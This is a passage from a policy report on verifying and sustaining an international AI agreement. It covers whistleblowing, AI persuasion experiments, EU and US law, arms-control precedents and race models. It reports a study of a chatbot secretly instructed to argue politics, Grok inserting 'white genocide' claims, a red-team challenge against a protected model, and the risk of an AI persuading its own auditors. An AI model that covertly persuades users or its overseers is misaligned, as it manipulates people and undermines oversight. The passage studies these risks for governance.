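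Resident auditors would see more than inspectors who visit occasionally. The treaty would place them in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research, including former AI companies. Barnett suggests copying the inspectors whom America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power stations. Auditors who attend meetings can learn why a team ran an experiment, which sensors don't record, but they can only watch organisations they know about.

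Whistleblowers matter more when a project is hidden. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, though their effect is uncertain. If 150 people know about a covert project and each independently has a 0.1% chance a year of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is about 22%. A government could make exposure less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, but the surest way to keep the secret is to employ fewer people. If AI did most of the research and only 15 people were involved, the chance of secrecy would rise to 86%.

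## Experiments on AI persuasion and rules to restrict it

Most checks on an AI agreement ultimately depend on human judgement. Auditors decide whether a company's explanation is honest, officials decide whether to act on it, and voters decide whether the limits are worth keeping. An AI system that could reliably change people's minds could weaken an agreement by influencing any of these decisions, without breaking any rule about chips.

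*AI Persuasion*, a topic page on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, defines AI persuasion as the ability of AI systems to influence human beliefs, decisions and behaviour. The page lists early essays on the danger by Kokotajlo and by Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. Companies could also misuse AI persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that opposed a ceiling on training could have its chatbot argue against it to millions of voters.

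MIRI's draft treaty has no article on persuasion. The most specific restrictions come from the European Union, whose AI Act bans some manipulative systems, and from AI companies. OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 set a ceiling by ruling out the release of any model whose persuasive ability the company rated above "medium". OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium". In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and left it to the company's usage rules. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

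### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can out-argue people. It reports four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject.

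The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against control | AI's lead |
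|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, and the others from all three combined. The coached debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

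Limiting the AI to human length and speed worked much better and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

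Experiments in 2025 with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues had already suggested that AI persuades mainly through information. Of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Personalizing messages added little. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor having the reader interact with the AI did much better than one generic message.

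AI persuasion has smaller effects on support for candidates than on views about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports American trials in which a six-minute chat moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, still more than a typical video advertisement does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven.

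### Hidden argument in everyday use

All these experiments arranged the conversations they studied. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between whether a voter receives a message and whether the voter then accepts it. An experiment that pays people to talk politics with a chatbot doesn't test whether they would receive its message outside the study.

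Velez and colleagues tested both hidden and open persuasion by chatbots. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to a general-purpose chatbot the team had built. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary version and had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

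The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When responses are treated as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

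The chatbot found an opening to mention basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject come up, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, yet their views moved no further. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

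Timing may explain part of the gap, since the team measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the hidden argument in the last day, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations, which is twice the figure for everyone who received it but still only two-fifths of the effect of open argument.

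Taken at face value, the two results mean that openly persuading about 5% of voters, once each, would shift the total vote as much as eight weeks of hidden argument with all voters. The difficulty is getting that 5% to talk to an AI about voting. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

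The finding is good evidence that a company could not quietly swing an election by changing a few lines of its assistant's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a model trained to persuade, which the team did not test, or about a campaign that contacts voters itself.

### Lasting change and action

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that AI conversations reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could make people more confident.

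A campaign that reached voters in the last week before a vote would lose little of its effect to this fading. For support for a treaty over decades, it matters more whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and nobody has tested that properly. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of a growing effect over eight weeks, but their doses were tiny.

AI can also get people to act. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the effect had vanished. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that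 AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points in experiments with 14,779 people. The paper found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a regulator who tested only a system's effect on opinions could miss one that is good at getting people to act.

The largest gap is that no experiment has tested whether AI can persuade the people who oversee it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful aims could try to influence its auditors, but their participants were untrained members of the public with no stake in the answer. Auditors have more time, colleagues to consult and a reason to be suspicious, but they also depend on the system to explain work that few people can follow. Until someone runs that experiment, a sensible precaution would be to limit how much and how fast a system may write to its overseers,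 since those limits removed AI's advantage over debaters.

### What the law now prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related clause covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

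There is hardly any enforcement record to judge. According to a European Commission review of the bans, they took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, and countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities. For the first 18 months, then, nobody could impose those fines. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the powers the Commission's AI Office has held since August 2026, including the power to demand documents and gain access to general-purpose models to evaluate them.

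Disclosure rules are more common. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required certain AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to Sorainen (2026), another law firm. A California law in force since 2019 forbids misleading people about whether a bot is artificial in order to influence a vote or a sale. California and New York also require companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI in some circumstances, with repeated reminders for children in California and for all users in New York. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Chinese draft rules published that December would have barred human-like chatbots from emotionally manipulating users and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

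Limits on particular uses are less advanced. The AI Act classes systems meant to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. A package of amendments has postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duties will not apply during national elections held in the EU before then.

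### Whether disclosure works

A label telling people that they are talking to an AI may not make them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought AI had written it.

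Disclosing a chatbot's purpose might do more than disclosing that it is AI. Users of the secretly instructed chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that people who detect bias may also be harder to persuade, so a label reading "this assistant argues for Candidate X, whose campaign pays for it" would be more useful than one reading "this is AI". Advertising law already requires something similar of human campaigns.

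The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the 2026 American midterm campaigns, Fortune reported in October. More than 70% carried no disclosure of this. The videos ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

That figure measures disclosure, not lawbreaking. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write a special rule for AI in campaign advertising. State laws differ, and many cover only deceptive depictions of real people shortly before an election, so a campaign that generated a picture of a wheat field often had no legal duty to label it. To measure compliance, someone would have to sort the videos by state, date and content. The figure does show that campaigns seldom label AI content voluntarily, so a disclosure rule would need a clear duty and someone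 to check compliance.

### Three products under four rules

Persuasive AI systems could include a health chatbot that urges smokers to quit, a canvassing bot that texts voters on behalf of a candidate, and a companion app that pleads with lonely users to stay when they try to log off.

| Rule | Health chatbot | Canvassing bot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Allowed if it is honest | Allowed if it argues openly; false claims might breach the ban | Banned if the pleading impairs users' decisions and causes significant harm |
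| Disclosure | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label, though users already know |
| Limits on political or emotional uses | Allowed, unless appeals to fear count as emotional | Banned or licensed | Restricted, perhaps out of existence |
| Ceiling on persuasive ability | May have to use a weaker model | Weaker in each chat, but just as many chats | Little change if users respond to attachment more than argument |

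Article 5 fits the companion app best, because the harm comes from a technique that exploits a weakness. Proving a violation would be slow, since a regulator would have to show that the app's pleading led to a decision and that the decision led to significant harm. The ban largely doesn't cover the canvassing bot. The most effective method in the experiments was to give people many claims in an open argument, which isn't subliminal and isn't deceptive if the claims are true.

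A limit on political uses would cover canvassing bots without affecting medical uses. It is easy to state, but a campaign could present its bot as a neutral voting guide, and a voter can start a political conversation with no campaign involved by asking a general assistant about tax policy. A rule against personal targeting would be narrower. It would protect privacy, but the 2025 experiments suggest it would do little to reduce the persuasive effect.

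A limit on emotional uses has the opposite problem for the companion app, because emotional conversation is the product. Lawmakers could instead forbid particular conduct, such as discouraging users from leaving or asking for money during a crisis. Experiments with strangers are a poor guide here because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, existing relationships can make messages unusually effective.

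A ceiling on ability is the bluntest of the four. If set at the level of the best human debaters, it would already exclude the models in the experiments from hospitals as well as campaigns. A cap on the length and speed of messages, applied only to political bots, would reduce persuasion by much the same amount without changing the model. The campaign could still hold as many conversations at once as it could pay for, so the cap would put one bot on equal terms with one canvasser but leave rich campaigns with an advantage over poor ones.

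### Informing, persuading and free speech

A problem for all these rules is that informing someone is often the best way to persuade them. A smoker who learns how quickly the risk of a heart attack falls after quitting has received both information and an argument. Banning false claims would be easier to justify than banning persuasive ones, and it would leave people better informed. But it would not make AI much less persuasive, because accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants were also poor at telling them apart, and their feeling that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

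In the United States, the First Amendment limits the options further. Courts protect political speech most strongly, and a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Supreme Court has held that even deliberate lies do not automatically lose First Amendment protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. Courts have been more willing to accept disclosure rules. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for political advertising in *Citizens United* (2010), which also freed companies to spend on elections.

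American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept Character.AI's argument that it does. A political campaign's bot has a stronger claim to protection than a companion app, because people wrote its message and chose its audience. American law is therefore likely to give the most protection to campaign bots, the use that lawmakers writing election rules would most want to limit.

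That protection matters because a government that is allowed to decide which arguments are too persuasive can silence its opponents. China's rules for generative AI already require content to uphold "core socialist values". In a treaty on AI, each government would also have an interest in restricting foreign persuasion while exempting its own.

### How an enforcer could test

Hidden persuasion leaves evidence in a chatbot's conversations. Velez and colleagues propose independent audits that send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for new, more political answers. If a chatbot mentioned basic income as often as in their experiment, an auditor would need 87 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. A single mention would not prove hidden persuasion, because an unmodified chatbot might also raise the subject, so the auditor would need a baseline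 for comparison. The auditor would also need some idea of which subject to look for. Reading the chatbot's instructions would be quicker, but it would miss a bias that a developer had trained into the model.

Measuring ability is also practical if the conversation is open. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated AI's lead to within about 1.5 points using about 1,000 conversations per group. The tester would have to use the best known prompts and perhaps extra training, or the result would understate what a determined campaign could achieve. Small effects in ordinary use are much harder to measure. A reliable test for a 1-point shift would need about 37,000 people, by a rough calculation from the margin of error in the eight-week experiment. That is about fourteen times as many people as completed the experiment.

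Both methods work only if the enforcer knows which system to test. A large company's assistant is easy to find, but a campaign or a foreign agency could run an openly downloadable model on a few of its own chips and text voters from ordinary phone numbers. The enforcer might not learn of it until a voter complained. Phone companies and messaging services could look for accounts that write hundreds of words a second, but an operator could avoid that check by slowing the bot to human speed, though the bot would then lose its advantage over a skilled canvasser.

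## What past arms control and research bans show

No government has yet signed an agreement to limit AI capabilities, so evidence about how long one might last has to come from agreements on other technologies, mostly weapons.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Size, guns and total tonnage of warships | Declarations and naval attachés, no inspections | 1923–1936 |
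| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | International inspections | Since 1970 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | 1972–2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | Self-reporting | Since 1975 |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and air sampling | Since 1989 |
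| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | 1994–2009 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | 2011–2026 |

### Ships, missile defences and warheads

The Washington Naval Treaty resembles a compute ceiling because it set numerical limits on ships not yet built. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so the parties managed without inspectors. They competed in cruisers instead of battleships, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. A compute ceiling would similarly push developers towards better data and methods.

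Several parties broke the treaty in spirit or outright. Nobody could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the limits ended on the earliest date the text allowed. Finke counts the treaty as a relative success. It held for as long as it was binding, but Japan's departure suggests that by the end it held in large part because the parties could not leave sooner.

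The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences because a country that could stop a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first. Satellites were enough to verify compliance, since the radars involved are enormous. American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the breach six years later. The treaty remained in force despite that violation, but American interests later changed, and the United States withdrew in 2002. It used a clause that let either side leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush argued that the treaty stood in the way of defences against terrorists and rogue states, none of which had signed it.

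The START treaties had far more intrusive checks. Under START I, inspectors lived beside certain missile factories and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START I counted launchers and assigned a number of warheads to each, whereas New START limited deployed warheads directly, at 1,550 a side, and let inspectors count them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union had inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they opened their long-range forces to inspection. This supports starting AI inspections early, at sites where little is at stake.

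New START lost its inspections because of a dispute outside the treaty. Inspections paused during the pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits, but the U.S. State Department (2025) could not determine whether it had stayed within 1,550 warheads in 2024 because the department no longer had inspections or data. A dispute over Taiwan could disrupt an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way. China broke off nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

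The treaty expired in February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow offered to keep the limits and that Washington wanted a better deal that included China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) attributes China's reluctance to its smaller arsenal of somewhat more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. In November the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement. A country that is catching up has little reason to freeze the gap, and China is also catching up in AI.

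### The treaties that have lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 members. Five of them may keep nuclear weapons, and the rest promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb, and they are rare and give off radiation. Chips would play a similar role in plans for AI agreements, but unlike a kilogram of plutonium, the same chips can produce more dangerous results each year as methods improve.

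Early nuclear inspections dealt mainly with sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers, and Baker knows of no major failure where those powers fully apply, though there have been few serious attempts to test them. Outsiders also help uncover secret programmes. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's in 2002. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran then reduced its compliance.

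Only North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and many governments do not recognise its departure. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty has probably lasted because most members did not badly want a bomb, or had an ally with one, and because membership brings help with civilian nuclear power. It is now under strain. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, this time mainly because of disputes over Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran's inspected nuclear sites, which should worry anyone drafting an AI treaty that relies on both declarations and the threat of force, because attackers can use declarations to find targets.

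The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. Wasil and colleagues report that it employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, followed by Ken Alibek in 1992.

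The Soviet case weakens plans that depend on whistleblowers. Fifty thousand people worked in secret over 16 years, a total of 800,000 person-years, with only one decisive defection. Even if only a tenth of the staff understood what they were working on, each of those who did had about a 0.001% chance per year of exposing it. At that rate, a covert AI project with 150 staff would have a 98% chance of staying secret for ten years, compared with 22% if each had a 0.1% chance per year. The rate would be higher in an open society, since Soviet scientists could rarely travel and had much to fear, but a covert project would probably not be located in an open society.

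Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the result in 2001. It argued that a country could still hide work at sites it didn't have to declare, and it was concerned that inspections could expose companies' secrets. Both objections also apply to AI. Governments have accepted stronger inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft instead requires its council to approve such an inspection before it can begin.

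The Montreal Protocol is the best example of limits that grew tighter over time. Governments first signed the Vienna Convention of 1985, which mainly committed them to research on the ozone layer. Two years later the protocol set binding cuts in the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Members can tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty, a procedure that would suit a compute ceiling. The protocol also restricts trade with non-members and pays poorer countries to comply. Scientists can check national reports by sampling the air. In 2018 they detected unexpected emissions of a banned chemical and traced a large share of them to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery.

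Industry could comply because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Narrow AI tools might replace general-purpose systems for some uses, but no company would consider them equivalent.

### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Five treaties keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Together they cover about 100 countries. Members may not make, acquire, test or possess nuclear weapons, or let others station them on their territory. They can still have nuclear power, and IAEA inspectors check that no material goes missing. The oldest of the five, signed at Tlatelolco in Mexico City in 1967, also created a regional agency to oversee compliance.

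Members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone cannot keep it safe by themselves, because other countries hold the weapons. Each treaty therefore has a protocol in which the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. All five have ratified the protocol for Latin America. The United States signed those for Africa and the South Pacific in 1996 but has never ratified them. For at least 29 years none of the five signed the one for Southeast Asia, partly because that zone extends far out to sea and could restrict their submarines. Governments can also break such promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, among others, and Russia invaded it in 2014.

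Nuclear-weapon-free zones have worked largely because most members had no weapons to give up. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programmes, fully joined the Latin American zone only in 1994, after they began inspecting each other. South Africa dismantled its bombs before the African treaty existed. A zone can confirm a country's decision not to compete, but there is little sign that one has ever led a country to make that decision.

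A nuclear-weapon-free zone keeps a technology out of a region, whereas Plan A would allow advanced AI only inside monitored zones. Plan A would also bind the two leading powers, which are asked only for a promise under the nuclear zones.

The comparison is even weaker for software. A warhead has to travel to its target, and a country can search ships and aircraft for it. But a model running in Texas can answer a user in Peru within a second, and a copy of its weights can cross a border on a disk or through a cable. A region that banned advanced AI would therefore have to block foreign services as well as local data centres. A promise by outside powers not to use AI against the region would also be hard to enforce, since the victim of a cyberattack or a persuasion campaign may never learn who was behind it. A geographical rule makes sense for chips, which stay where someone puts them. *AI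 Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with controlling what the chips produce, which is that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can confirm, while no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens.

### Bans on a line of research

A ban on AI that improves AI would restrict research itself, and the nearest precedents come from biology. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of babies. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban. Still, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. This restraint has required little sacrifice, because Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts and few people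 want a cloned baby enough to accept such odds.

Germ-line editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, is a harder test for a ban because it could prevent inherited disease. The rules for editing embryos in a laboratory differ from those for starting a pregnancy with edited embryos. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries. None allowed such pregnancies and 70 had clear policies against them, but 11 allowed the laboratory work.

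In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. He had altered the CCR5 gene to protect them from HIV, which their father carried. At the time, China prohibited this only through guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws. The ethics committee responsible did not follow the rules. Scientists around the world condemned him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China later changed its civil and criminal codes to forbid implanting edited embryos.

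The gene-editing case shows that a norm without inspections can fail and then recover. The violation led to stricter law, and no wave of imitators followed. But the punishment came after the births. Punishment after the fact may be tolerable when the harm falls on a few children, but it would be useless if one run of self-improvement were enough to lose control. An AI violation would also be harder to detect. The scientist had to involve parents and a clinic, and the baby's DNA could be tested, but the weights produced by an AI company that broke a ban would look like any others.

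Since then the taboo has weakened. Zou and colleagues note that the main professional society for stem-cell research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted" in 2021. The World Health Organization published a governance framework that year, due for review within three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no published assessment by the end of 2025. Laboratory work has continued. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports edits to single-cell embryos. Investors have also funded start-ups in the field. 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes two that closed and a third, Preventive, that raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam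 Altman. Another company, Origin Genomics, argues that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos could outweigh the risks, according to Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

Because the rules allowed laboratory research to continue, the forbidden step becomes easier each year. A law that banned only fully automated AI research would have the same weakness, and the financial pressure against it would far exceed $30 million.

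### How an AI agreement might end

Finke surveyed most of these treaties, along with the Paris climate agreement and a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, to see how an agreement on AI might end. None contains a condition that would end the whole agreement once met. They mostly set out how a single member may leave.

An AI agreement needs more than that, because many of its supporters want the benefits of advanced AI eventually. Finke therefore compares seven types of relaxation condition against four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real risk, and verifiable if members can tell when they have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a government can still get out after its views change, and it has precedent if something similar has worked before. Assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, he ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty,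 verifiability and precedent.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One shared project for all members | Medium | High | Low | Low |
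| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements, and some are generous. He rates "no incidents" medium for accuracy but warns that a period without incidents under restrictions would reveal little about what would happen without them. Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's defences, is the only type he rates high on accuracy, and it is hard to assess. In one experiment he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none got it to answer all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so relaxing a limit because of the first result would have been a mistake.

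His recommendation combines several types. The limits would apply at once, for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and be accepted by the members. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal follows the Vienna Convention, which left the details to the Montreal Protocol but, unlike this proposal, imposed no binding cuts in the meantime.

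If an agreement expires unless its members renew it, a government that wants the limits gone need only refuse every proposal. New START lapsed in much this way. The NPT offers a better model. After 25 years, its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period, with no option to let it lapse. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could likewise continue by default until its members approved conditions for relaxing it.

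Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which matches the fastest construction of a leading data centre. Members could therefore leave the agreement before an outsider with enough chips could finish a site and train a model at the limit. Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause because of the disputes over how countries left the NPT and the ABM Treaty.

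That reasoning depends on a ceiling so high that reaching it takes one of the largest data centres. About 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in a month, and an outsider could install that many in weeks. No practical notice period would be short enough, so members would have to rely on keeping chips away from outsiders.

### How far the precedents reach

Past arms agreements with verification requirements are too few and too closely linked to support statistical conclusions about what makes an agreement last. Baker counts just over a dozen nuclear agreements with such requirements, and only two other major arms treaties with them since the Second World War. These agreements share participants and causes, so the end of the Cold War or the invasion of Ukraine affected several at once.

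The famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians study signed treaties much more often than failed proposals, such as the American plan of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Violations enter the record only if somebody discovers them, so a treaty would look like a success if a programme like Biopreparat violated it and stayed secret.

Older technologies also changed more slowly. A limit of 1,550 warheads meant almost the same thing in 2026 as in 2011. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a ceiling on training compute kept for the same 15 years would end up permitting models that would have needed 14 million times as much compute at the start. AI also has a mass consumer market, which warheads never had. Of the treaties in the table, only the Montreal Protocol cut deeply into a large consumer industry, and that industry could sell substitutes.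 Critics have objected for such reasons to the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports several proposals to borrow separate functions from different institutions instead.

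## Models of whether an agreement would hold

Few past agreements are comparable, so researchers have turned to game theory, which works out what each party would do if it followed its own interests and expected the others to do the same. The results depend on quantities nobody can measure, so the models are more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting whether a particular agreement would survive.

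### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI with no agreement between them. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

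A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

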